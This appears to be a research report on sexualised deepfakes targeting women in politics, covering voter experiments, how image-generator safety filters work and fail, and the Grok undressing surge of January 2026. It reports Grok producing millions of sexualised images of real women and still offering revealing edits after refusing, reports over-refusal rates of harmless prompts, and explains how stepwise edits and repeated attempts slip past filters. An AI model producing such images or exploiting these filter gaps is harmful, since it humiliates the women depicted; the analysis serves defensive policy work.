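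Two experiments found no evidence that seeing abuse of politicians puts other people off politics. In *Exposure to online abuse of politicians does not scare citizens away from politics*, researchers showed people real insults, sexist remarks and threats aimed at politicians, then measured their willingness to take part in politics, including by running for office. The other experiment, described below with the evidence on voters, used explicit deepfakes and found no evidence that viewers' own political ambition declined. But most people never seriously consider running, so an average over the public could hide an effect on the few women who do. The 49% of affected women in the German survey who had thought of avoiding exposed posts are closer to that group.

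### What would settle the question

Researchers would need to follow a large group of women from before any deepfake appeared until after the next election. The group should include everyone on an official list of candidates and office-holders, even those who later lose or resign, because a volunteer sample would again depend on who chooses to answer. Repeated searches like those in the parliamentary audits could date each woman's first deepfake. Researchers could then compare targeted women with untargeted women of similar age, rank and prominence, using questionnaires and public records of speeches, posts and candidacies. The questionnaires would have to ask about sexualised deepfakes separately from other abuse.

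A German study meets some of these conditions. The Criminological Research Institute of Lower Saxony (KFN) is repeatedly surveying politicians at local, state and federal level, and aims for a representative sample. According to KFN's *Factsheet erste Ergebnisse der Dunkelfeldbefragung* (2025), the group totals 22,264, and the first round ran from May 2024 to February 2025. Repeated rounds can show whether a change in attitude follows an attack. They may also catch the opposite reaction. One politician said in an interview that abuse sometimes made them defiant, and they gave the work even more time.

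Even a well-designed study may fail to detect an effect because deepfakes still target few women. Suppose one woman in five normally leaves office at an election and a deepfake raises this to three in ten. With ten comparison women for each targeted woman, a study would need about 180 targeted women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If about one woman in fifty is targeted, as in the national parliaments, the study would have to start with roughly 9,000 women and would probably need to cover several countries. If a much smaller study found no effect, that would be weak evidence that deepfakes have none.

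### Do voters punish the woman in the picture?

Here the evidence comes from experiments, which are better at establishing causes, although few have used sexualised deepfakes. The most direct test is *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects*, a preregistered experiment with 1,904 people in the United States. Each saw a mock social media feed with an invented male or female politician in an explicit, private or control image. Those who saw the explicit deepfakes liked the politician less, rated them lower on trustworthiness, competence and leadership, and were less willing to vote for them.

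These differences were statistically significant but could still be small. If the participants were split evenly among the three kinds of image, about 635 people saw each kind, enough to make any difference above roughly 0.11 standard deviations significant. Researchers usually call even 0.2 a small effect. The politicians were also fictitious, so viewers had nothing else to judge them by. Such an image might do less damage to a minister voters have watched for ten years than to a first-time candidate they know only from the fake.

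Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the explicit images hurt male politicians more than female ones. Women could still lose more votes overall, because men are so rarely targeted. In the national parliaments, women's rate of exposure was about 32 times men's. If each fake reduced a man's support by twice as much as a woman's, the average woman's expected loss would still be about 16 times the average man's.

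It is less clear whether labelling an image as fake repairs the damage. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested 2,085 people with fakes implicating an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Fake videos, whether deepfakes or ordinary edits, harmed the politician's reputation and made people less willing to vote for them, while text-only fakes did not. A fact-check by journalists greatly reduced the damage and in some cases removed it.

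Other experiments are less encouraging. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on a study in which standard fact-checks did not undo all the harm. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) describes an experiment with 802 people in which a deepfake worsened views of a politician even though viewers did not find it very credible. Neither study used sexual deepfakes.

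A fact-check works by correcting a belief. If voters turn against a politician because they think she took a bribe, learning that the video is fake removes their reason. A sexualised deepfake may do its damage through disgust or ridicule, which people can feel even when they know the image is fake, as Rana Ayyub's case suggests. Results from fake corruption videos may therefore not carry over to fake nudes. An experiment to test this would have to show one group an explicit image with a label, another the same image without one, and a third no image.

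Attacks on women can also backfire. Hayes, Lawless and Kurtz (2020) ran two national survey experiments in the United States on campaign messages that used gender stereotypes against a woman candidate. They found no evidence that the messages harmed her. More often, the man who made the attack lost support, especially when the attack was explicit and took place in a Democratic primary. But voters in those experiments knew which rival was responsible and could punish him. Sexualised deepfakes often come from anonymous accounts, and people may see them without any sign of who made them or why.

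## How do filters on hosted image generators work, and how well?

Labels and fact-checks may do little for a woman once people have seen a sexualised deepfake of her, so it matters how often generators refuse to make one. Companies that run hosted models check each request several times. In tests that OpenAI has published since 2025, these checks stopped between 96% and 99.5% of attempts to obtain banned sexual images. Even a filter that rarely fails lets many banned images through when people make billions of images. Almost none of OpenAI's tests covered the most relevant case here, in which someone tries to sexualise an ordinary photograph of a real woman. Google publishes its rules but hardly any test results.

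### One request, from upload to ban

The man in the earlier example could upload the councillor's portrait to a large hosted service instead of a nudifier app and ask for a nude version. OpenAI describes the checks ChatGPT Images 2.5 applies to such requests.

First, a language model reads the request and refuses it if it breaks the company's policy. Simpler systems look for banned words, but *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces many wrong refusals to sensitive words in harmless prompts. Word lists also miss harmful requests that contain no banned word, and newer generators can act on these. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,184 prompts to each of two diffusion models and five newer models that handle language and images together, with all outside filters switched off. The newer models produced more unsafe images, partly because they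 could follow indirect wording and other languages, while the diffusion models often returned garbled pictures that counted as safe. A prompt check therefore has to understand language at least as well as the generator does.

The next check covers the uploaded photograph. OpenAI looks for known child abuse material with hash matching, which reduces each file to a short code and compares it with the codes of images that investigators have already identified. A new image has no code on the list, so the service also needs classifiers, programs that sort images into categories. For its GPT-4o generator, OpenAI built one that labels each upload as showing no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult or a photorealistic child. If a picture shows both an adult and a child, the label should be "child". At launch, the service did not allow edits to photographs of children.

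The councillor's portrait would pass all of these checks because it shows a clothed adult. The prompt alone does not reveal the abuse either, since a request to remove the clothes would be harmless if the picture showed a shop dummy. Images 2.5 therefore also analyses the photograph and the prompt together.

Developers may also train the generator itself to refuse requests. ChatGPT Images 2.0 has a "thinking" mode that tends to turn a banned request into an acceptable picture. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), prompts written to produce banned images succeeded 6.7% of the time in this mode and 22.0% in the ordinary one, before any filter acted. Google's generators also seem to refuse some requests independently of their adjustable filters. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, a Google forum user, TKR_Josh, complained that refusals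 continued with every adjustable filter off.

If a request passes the earlier checks, a monitoring model examines the finished picture before the user sees it. This check has the advantage of judging the actual image rather than a guess about it. But by then any fake already exists, if only briefly on the company's server, and the user will receive it if the model misses it.

The last measure is to penalise the account. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), on a video generator, describes automated checks and human review that look for patterns of misuse and lead to penalties, which users can contest. Such penalties could prevent many sexualised images, because a few people make many of the requests. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) traced 1,526 conversations in which Grok produced a sexualised image to 839 users. The 170 users with more than one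 such conversation accounted for 56.2% of the total, and nine users accounted for 20.3%. Suspending those nine early could have prevented up to a fifth of the cases, unless they had opened new accounts.

### How a picture becomes a score

A classifier doesn't recognise nudity as a person does. It turns the picture into numbers, and the numbers into a score. The safety checker for Stable Diffusion shows this in a simple form. It converts each image into a long list of numbers, v, arranged so that similar pictures have similar lists. It then compares v with stored lists, c, that stand for unsafe concepts:

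similarity = (v · c) / (|v| |c|)

The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The checker blocks the image if its similarity to any unsafe concept passes a set limit. Cheng and colleagues tested this checker with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and found that about 60% of prompts for banned sexual content still produced a harmful image. They blame the short list of concepts and the weakness of the comparison.

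Other classifiers learn from examples. People label thousands of pictures as allowed or banned, and training adjusts the network until it gives banned pictures high scores, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator then chooses a threshold. If it is 0.7, the service blocks an image that scores 0.71 and delivers one that scores 0.69.

No threshold separates the two groups perfectly, because their scores overlap. A press photograph of a swimmer may score higher than a fake that shows a minister in transparent clothing. Two rates describe how well a given threshold does:

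recall = banned images blocked / all banned images

false-block rate = lawful images blocked / all lawful images

Lowering a filter's blocking threshold catches more abusive content but also blocks more harmless content. Unless the operator builds a better classifier, it can't reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other, so it has to decide which is worse.

OpenAI made that choice openly in its GPT-4o classifier, which it tuned to label doubtful cases as children. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier correctly labelled 97% of the 1,113 photorealistic children but only 78% of the 919 photorealistic adults. It recognised 99% of all the photorealistic people as people, so it must have labelled nearly all of the roughly 200 misclassified adults as children. The service refused to edit photographs of children, so about one in five adults in that test would have been unable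 to edit their own picture. The same error would have given a young-looking councillor some protection against other people editing their photograph.

Google lets developers who build on its image models set some filter thresholds themselves, including separate ones for harassment and sexually explicit content. This leaves part of the decision about what to block to companies the public has never heard of. But one developer who had set the thresholds wrote in *Safety Filters not working for gemini-2.5-flash-image* that users were still making "borderline explicit" content.

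### What OpenAI and Google have published

OpenAI gives the most detail, and the table shows its results for adult sexual content. The middle column shows the share of attempts in which no banned image reached the user, and the right-hand column shows the share of permitted requests that the system did not refuse.

| Model and test | Banned images stopped | Permitted requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
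| GPT-4o, March 2025, prompts from human testers | 97.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o, March 2025, machine-written prompts | 99.2% | 85.9% |
| Sora 2 (video), September 2025, no real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Sora 2 (video), September 2025, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | 97.9% | Not given |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5 Flare, September 2026 | 99.0% | Not given |
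| ChatGPT Images 2.5 Sunburst, September 2026 | 99.5% | Not given |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because OpenAI used different prompts each time. For Sora 2, it also tested the filters alone, on videos from a version of the model that didn't refuse requests. All the prompts were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't measure error rates in ordinary use.

The apparent progress in 2026 is based on very few images. The percentages fit a set of 193 sexual prompts, in which case four banned images got through with Images 2.0, two with Flare and one with Sunburst. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. OpenAI reports that none of the differences between the models was statistically significant.

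In the GPT-4o results, adding chat-model refusals to the filters reduced banned images but increased wrongful refusals. With filters alone, 2.9% of the human testers' sexual prompts produced a banned image, and the system wrongly refused 8.8% of permitted prompts. With both safeguards, these rates were 2.1% and 11.6%.

Extra layers also help less than simple multiplication suggests. In the ordinary mode of Images 2.0, across all kinds of banned content, the prompt check alone caught 77.2% of 685 banned images and the image check alone caught 87.3%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the share slipping past both would be

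0.228 × 0.127 ≈ 0.029

or about 20 images. In fact 27 got through, 3.9% of the total. Some images are difficult for both checks, and people who want to abuse the system have every reason to look for them.

None of the results for still images covers the councillor's case separately. The results for Sora 2 come closest, but it makes video, and at launch OpenAI restricted uploads of photographs showing a realistic person. For Images 2.5, OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "Other", together with religious satire and attempts to trick the system. In that category, 1.64% of prompts got a banned image past Sunburst and 1.53% past Flare, but there is no way to tell how many of these images showed a real woman undressed.

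Google's documents contain much less detail. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026), Google DeepMind bans sexually explicit content and harassment, and lists safety filtering among its precautions. Both cards give detailed scores for picture quality but no safety results for generated images. The *Imagen 4 Model Card*, for an earlier Google DeepMind generator, mentions tests for "explicit sexualization, and over-sexualization" and gives the outcome as "similar to or better than" that of Imagen 3. Without a figure for Imagen 3, this doesn't show how well the filter works.

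Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* gives safety numbers for text as changes from an earlier model, such as −3.9% for violations in written answers, so a reader can't work out the violation rate itself.

Outside testers have still obtained sexualised images from OpenAI's and Google's generators, according to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) and *Safety Evaluation of Google’s Gemini Nano Banana Image Model* (2025). The Google test had only 21 images, too few to show how often this happens.

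Judging how well these filters protect women in public life requires the failure rate for sexual edits of real adults' photographs and the false-block rate at the same threshold. OpenAI gave false-block rates in 2025 but left them out of its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, so readers can't tell whether the better 2026 scores came from better classifiers or just stricter thresholds. Those two cards also omit how many people try to make such edits, how many succeed after several attempts, and how many lose their accounts over it.

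### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a service receives a million edits a day and 5% of them are abusive. Its filter catches 98% of the abusive edits and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones. These numbers are invented.

| | Abusive edits | Lawful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 49,000 | 9,500 |
| Let through | 1,000 | 940,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | 950,000 |

The filter lets through 1,000 abusive images a day and blocks 9,500 lawful edits. If the operator lowers the threshold so that the filter catches 99.5% of abuse but blocks 3% of lawful edits, it lets through only 250 abusive images a day but blocks 28,500 lawful edits, three times as many. That is about 25 more lawful edits blocked for each additional abusive image stopped.

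The balance also depends on how common abuse is. If only one edit in a thousand is abusive, the original filter lets through 20 fakes a day and blocks 9,990 lawful edits. About nine in ten of its blocks are then mistakes, although its accuracy has not changed. An operator who hears mostly from angry, innocent customers may be tempted to loosen it.

Repeated attempts change the picture for the woman depicted. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

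1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a filter misses 2% of abusive prompts and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one image through is about 10% after five attempts, 18% after ten and just over 50% after 35. Real attempts aren't independent. A repeated request will usually be refused again, which lowers the chance, while a person who learns from each refusal raises it. A published failure rate per prompt is therefore a poor guide to a determined abuser's chance of success. Under the same assumption of independence, a service that suspended an account at its third blocked attempt would hold the chance to about 6%, so penalties matter as much as a slightly better classifier.

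Actual volumes are far larger than in the example. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with its tools. If one in 100,000 were an abusive image that the filters missed, that would be 40,000 a week.

### What a picture can't tell a filter

An image doesn't show whether the person in it consented. A woman and a stranger could upload the same photograph of her and request the same revealing picture. Fontana and colleagues tried to separate such cases by the user's wording. In 57 of their 1,526 conversations, the user wrote as though they were the person shown, and in the rest they wrote about someone else. This can't prove consent, because an abuser can also write in the first person, and the researchers had no way to check.

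OpenAI handled consent separately in Sora 2 by blocking videos of real people except those who had opted in through a feature called "cameo", which let them control how others could use their likeness. A filter could also avoid the question of consent by refusing to sexualise anyone in a realistic photograph, but it would then refuse some people who have consented. It would still have to determine whether the person was real, which the three researchers who labelled a sample of the Grok conversations by hand sometimes couldn't do.

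A filter that relies on a list of famous people would probably miss a local councillor. When OpenAI lifted its block on adult public figures in 2025, it let them opt out instead. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's Joanne Jang says the company did not want to decide who was "important enough" for protection. That is a fair objection to a list drawn up by the company, but an opt-out list puts the work on the woman, who has to know it exists and repeat the request at every company that keeps one.

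Software also could not reliably classify the people targeted. Fontana and colleagues asked an AI model to use the pictures and the conversation to label each one a celebrity, a politician, a private individual or something else, and it was right 52% of the time. Two human annotators often disagreed too, since a face and a short profile rarely reveal that someone sits on a county council or reports for a local paper.

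What counts as sexual content is also unclear. The three annotators disagreed about whether some pictures were intimate and whether a requested change made them more so. Swimwear that is ordinary on a beach is degrading when someone edits it onto a picture of a minister at her desk. Norms also vary between countries, as the case of the Pakistani lawmaker's faked hug showed.

Small edits make filtering even harder. Three quarters of the conversations Fontana and colleagues studied combined more than one kind of change, and many of the changes would look innocent on their own. A filter that compares each new picture only with the previous one could approve every step. The researchers argue that safeguards should consider the whole conversation. A simple first step would be to compare the latest picture with the original photograph, since a hosted service has both.

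### Lawful pictures on the wrong side of the threshold

Cheng and colleagues measured over-blocking with prompts that sound risky but ask for nothing harmful. Of the harmless prompts close to sexual content, the hosted systems they tested refused between 34% (OpenAI's DALL·E 3, through its developer interface) and 68% (Google's Imagen 3), with Black Forest Labs' FLUX1.1 Pro at 62%. The same systems refused at least 98.5% of the prompts that asked for banned sexual content.

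Across systems and kinds of content, safer handling of harmful prompts tended to come with more refusals of harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly.

These refusal rates are higher than most users would encounter. Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model had often refused, and newer models have since replaced all three generators. In OpenAI's 2025 test on everyday prompts, the GPT-4o system wrongly refused only 0.7% of them. Most people never request images close to what the filters block, so wrongful refusals mainly affect people whose work or lives involve such images.

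In *Nano Banana Pro*, a forum thread about Gemini 3 Pro Image, users complain that Google's filter blocks ordinary advertising pictures of swimwear and lingerie. *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, written by someone in the lingerie trade, describes months of normal use followed by sudden, consistent refusals. These complaints can't establish how often the filter wrongly blocks images, but they show that a company can change a threshold overnight without telling the people who depend on it. The same filter could also block a life-drawing teacher, a clinic that needs a picture of a breast examination, or adults who want erotic images of themselves.

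Blocking a lawful request is a less serious mistake than letting a fake through. Someone whose lawful request fails can usually draw the picture, photograph it or use other software, but the councillor can't recall a fake once it is out. That justifies a strict threshold for realistic photographs of identifiable people, but not for drawings, medical diagrams or invented characters. OpenAI's Sora 2 results suggest that treating real people's likenesses separately needn't cause more mistakes. The filters missed less sexual content and blocked fewer harmless videos when a real person's likeness was involved. This is weak evidence, because the two sets of prompts may have differed in difficulty, but it is the only published comparison of its kind among these results.

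## What happened when Grok's safeguards were missing and then added?

OpenAI chose the prompts for its own tests, whereas Grok's case shows what the public did with a hosted generator that had few safeguards, and what changed when its owner added some. In the last days of 2025, anyone on X could reply to a photograph of a woman and have Grok edit it to show her in a bikini. By 8 January, Grok had posted between 1.8 million and three million sexualised images, depending on who counted and how. A week later, the share of its images on X that showed people in underwear, bikinis or similar had fallen from about half to under a tenth. A new filter probably explains most of that fall. A paywall also cut the number of images, but neither measure covered Grok's separate app and website, which continued to produce more explicit material.

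### From a bikini joke to a block

According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics, in August 2025 xAI gave Grok's own website a "Spicy Mode" that could produce full nudity. Grok also has a public account on X that replies when users mention it, and during December more and more people asked it to undress someone in a posted photograph.

Interest in Grok's image generation rose sharply after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

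| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X launches a feature for altering photographs with Grok |
| 31 December | Musk shares the bikini picture |
| 8–9 January 2026 | X limits image-making through the Grok account to paying users |
| 12 January | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14–15 January | X announces a technical block on putting real people in revealing clothing |

Sources differ by a day on the paywall and the block, perhaps because of time zones.

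Abusers requested and received the images in public. For AI Forensics' first study, *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. At least a quarter of all the mentions asked for an image. An abuser could therefore reply to a woman's own post, and the fake would appear beneath it, where her followers could see it. He didn't have to save a portrait, find an app or post the result himself. Only 30% of requesters had a profile picture that showed a face, but 83% of those appeared to be men.

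On X, Grok typically refused to produce nudes but agreed to put the people in photographs into revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Many of the images were therefore not sexualised deepfakes in the strict sense, but others came close or qualified. Conger and colleagues describe images of women drenched in fluids or holding sex toys.

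In mid-January, X blocked Grok worldwide from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing, but blocked it from generating new pictures of that kind only where they are illegal. This protects a local councillor better than a film star, since an abuser usually needs a photograph to make a deepfake of the councillor but may need only the film star's name.

### How many images did Grok make?

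Four teams measured Grok's output during the surge, and AI Forensics measured it again afterwards. Each share in the table is out of the images the Grok account posted on X.

| Who measured | Period | Images examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | 29 December–8 January | 20,000, chosen at random | Anyone in a sexual position, underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% |
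| New York Times | 1–7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised women | 41% |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 5–6 January | 24 hours of posts | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85% |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Not published | Minimal attire, as before | Under 10% |

The estimates differ mostly because the teams counted different things. AI Forensics found that 81% of the people in minimal attire were women, so about 43% of the images in its sample showed a woman dressed that way. That is close to the newspaper's 41%, although the two teams used different software on different days. Bouchaud had Google's Gemini model sort the images and checked 100 by hand. The newspaper used one model to find women and another to judge whether the picture was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. A check of 100 images can be off by ten percentage points, which is small compared with a fall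 from 53% to under 10%.

CCDH, a non-profit that studies online abuse, is the source of the widely quoted three million. The Decoder reproduces its calculation, in which 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualised and Grok had posted about 4.6 million in all:

12,995 / 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images, so chance is a minor problem. A bigger problem is that CCDH did not look at the prompts or the original photographs, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The three million can include pictures that were already revealing and pictures that people requested of themselves, so the figure is not a count of victims. Still, people seem to have rarely requested pictures of themselves in the Grok conversations that Fontana's team studied.

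The other well-known figure is 6,700 images an hour. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner, Dufresne (2026), said in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* that Grok had "at one point" generated well over 6,000 sexualised images an hour. The figure comes from an analysis by Oh, first published in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). It is a 24-hour average, though it is sometimes read as a peak. Other counts imply higher rates over longer periods. CCDH's three million over eleven days comes to about 11,400 an hour, and the newspaper's 1.8 million sexualised women over nine days to about 8,300. If either count is right, the busiest hour was well above 6,700.

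The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026) adds that the other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour on the day Oh studied. Grok's volume was about 85 times that. The comparison makes the specialist sites look slightly better than they are, since their images are likely to be more explicit. Even so, the best-known deepfake site held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to research that Conger and colleagues cite. Grok posted more sexualised images than that in an average day.

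### How many of the women were in public life?

Women in public life probably appear in a small share of Grok's sexualised images, though nobody has measured it. Gemini recognised a public figure in 6% of Bouchaud's 20,000 images. That percentage covers both sexes and every kind of picture, and the six people Gemini recognised most often were Donald Trump, Musk and four male footballers. About a third of the 350 or so public figures were political. They included Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the French politicians Anne Hidalgo and Manon Aubry, but Bouchaud doesn't report which of them Grok had sexualised.

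Recognisable public figures made up at most about 14% of the sexualised women. They appeared in 6% of the 20,000 images, or 1,200, and about 8,600 images showed women in minimal attire. The share would reach 14% only if all 1,200 were among the 8,600. The true share must be much lower, because so many of the 1,200 showed presidents and footballers.

The ceiling covers only faces that Gemini can identify, which probably leaves out most local councillors and reporters. *Follow-Up* by Copyleaks, which sells AI-detection software, describes how the abuse spread from celebrities to private individuals. On 3 January one user made about 50 requests for sexualised images of women at work, using office photographs and screenshots from webinars and conferences. Some of these women presumably had minor public roles.

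Even if only one in a hundred of the newspaper's 1.8 million images showed a woman in public life, Grok would have made 18,000 such images in nine days. CCDH's sample included images of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, and Kamala Harris, the former US vice president, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. The audits of parliaments did not search X, so they would mostly have missed such images.

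### Why did the share fall?

The Grok case comes close to a natural experiment, in which something changes that researchers did not arrange, while enough else stays the same for them to learn from it. In mid-January Grok was answering many of the same people, on the same platform, as two weeks before. But several things changed within days of each other, and the timing makes it hard to attribute any change in Grok's output to the announced block. AI Forensics took its second sample on 13 and 14 January, and X announced the block on the 14th or 15th, so most or all of the sample predates the announcement. X said it had already put the measures in place, so the filter may have been running for some days, but nobody outside the company knows when it started.

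The paywall is the obvious rival. It certainly reduced the number of images, as Conger and colleagues report. The share is another matter, because it would have fallen only if paying users asked for fewer sexualised images than everyone else. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them after it. Suppose the paywall alone explains the fall. Then at most 10% of verified users' images can have been sexualised all along, and the share f among everyone else's has to make up the rest:

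0.22 × 0.10 + 0.78 × f = 0.53

which gives f ≈ 0.65. Free users would have had to be at least six times as likely as paying ones to ask for such images. Some difference is plausible, since people who pay have given X their bank details, but a gap of that size is hard to believe.

Perhaps the craze passed. Firstpost's *Report reveals Grok AI created 3 million sexualised images* (2026) cites the firm Peryton Intelligence, which found that requests peaked at nearly 200,000 on 2 January, a week before the paywall. Oh's average three days later works out at about 160,000 images a day. Requests and images aren't the same measure, but together the figures suggest that demand was falling but had not collapsed. Fear of consequences may also have deterred people. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, and the next day Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would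 face consequences. Users made their requests publicly, often from accounts they had used for years.

Users leaving X is the weakest explanation for the fall in the share from 53% to under 10%. X's head of product reported record engagement on 6 January. Malaysia and Indonesia did block Grok the day before AI Forensics began its second sample, but the posts in the first sample were overwhelmingly in English, followed by Spanish, Portuguese, French, Turkish and Japanese. Losing two countries could hardly have caused so large a fall.

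The evidence for the filter is more direct, because people kept asking and Grok mostly stopped complying. Conger and colleagues write that after the block Grok "largely ignored" requests to dress women in bikinis, though it still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that Grok treated men and women differently, which a fading craze would not explain. Months later, users of Reddit and deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter moderation, which they would have no reason to do if they had lost interest.

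The two measures multiply. If paying users carried on as before and nobody else subscribed, the paywall would have left 22% of the images. The lower share would then have left at most 10/53 of the sexualised ones:

0.22 × 10/53 ≈ 0.04

On those assumptions, sexualised images on X fell by about 96%, and the paywall and the filter contributed roughly equally. This is a rough estimate, since the real number of images after 9 January is unknown and the fading craze would have reduced it further. The estimate is consistent with Social Media Today, which credits both the code changes and the paywall.

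A paywall is a poor safeguard, however, because it turns away artists as well as abusers. For about six days, X was in effect selling the ability to undress people in images.

### What the changes left open

Neither measure applied to Grok's own app and website, where images are private by default. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations from there and found that the overwhelming majority showed nudity or sexual activity, including deepfakes of political figures. There is no count from before the block, so nobody can say how many of the people X turned away went there instead. If many did, the fall on X overstates the overall fall in abuse. Even then, some women would have been spared public humiliation, because a fake in a private account does less damage than one posted under a woman's own photograph.

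Later tests kept finding failures on X too. In early February, after the new limits, Reuters had nine reporters try dozens of controlled prompts, and Grok still produced sexualised images, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). In April, NBC News found dozens of sexual images and videos of real people that users had posted on X over the previous month, many with women edited into more revealing clothes, according to the campaign group NCOSE (2026). Dozens in a month is far fewer than thousands an hour, but reporters searching by hand find only a fraction of what exists, so the two figures can't be used to measure the improvement.

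In June WIRED looked through hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos made without the consent of the women shown, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Some were photorealistic. Most of the women were celebrities, and one was the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The videos showed women partly clothed in the grip of a giant man, so some of them, like the bikini pictures, fall short of nudity but are plainly sexual and degrading. The site and X removed the material after WIRED asked about it.

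When WIRED gave similar requests to other services, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, while Gemini rejected one and fulfilled another. Researchers told WIRED that the filters added since January appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that such images had become noticeably rarer on X. The block dealt with the most common request, editing someone's photograph, but did less about invented scenes with famous women, which a user may be able to describe in words. The January announcement left this gap open, and it affects women in public life more than anyone else.

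No published count supports the researchers' judgement. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner also found that the companies' response was insufficient and that they had not shown their safeguards to be effective. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that the commissioner, Dufresne, asked them to suspend the tool until the safeguards were ready, and that they declined. They did promise quarterly reports and independent audits with evidence that the measures work, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). Those could show what share of abusive requests Grok fulfils. Outsiders will struggle to measure this themselves, because X blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, into sexualised images on the platform,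 according to Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*.

The evidence for autumn 2026 is a single small test. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes how the Guardian reporter Johana Bhuiyan gave chatbots a picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to change her clothes. Grok and ChatGPT both refused to remove her dress. Grok then offered a "less explicit version" in which the dress might become underwear, the kind of edit that X had promised in January to block for real people. The woman in the picture was AI-generated, so the test doesn't show that Grok would make the same offer for a real woman, though Grok would have to distinguish real women from AI-generated ones to treat them differently.

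Both chatbots removed the hijab when asked. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that they often treated this as a simple matter of styling. For a Muslim member of parliament who has never appeared in public with her hair uncovered, such an image could be a serious violation, and her opponents would know that. AI Forensics had already argued in January that rules based on "sexually explicit" images miss this problem.

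## Can the ability be kept out of a model's weights, and does it stay out?

X could block Grok's bikini edits within days because Grok ran on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model has to build in safeguards before release, because it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. It can leave sexual images out of the training data, or retrain the finished model to avoid producing them. Either measure can make a freshly downloaded model much worse at producing nudity, and the retraining methods have improved a great deal since 2023. But no published method reliably stops someone from training the ability back in.

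### A filter that the user controls

The safety checker described earlier, which came with the first version of Stable Diffusion, is a separate program that runs after the generator, so someone who downloads the files can run only the generator. Kamachee and colleagues describe the checker as trivial to disable and concentrate on measures that users can't remove so easily.

Even a classifier that caught every fake would not solve this, because it would do nothing on a computer where nobody ran it. A supplied filter does help people who don't want to come across nudity by accident, and businesses that want a clean product and leave the filter on. The man with a grudge against the councillor is in neither group, so any protection for her has to be in the weights.

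### Leaving sexual images out of the training data

A model trained on few images of naked bodies should be bad at drawing them. Stability AI tried this approach with Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, three months after the first version. It trained the model on images from LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned pictures from the web, after removing those that the collection's own classifier had marked as adult. A larger successor, SDXL, followed in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted the models that users had derived from each version and published on Civitai, a popular model-hosting site.

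| Version | Adult-tagged derivatives | Adult-tagged per other derivative | Other derivatives (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x, unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
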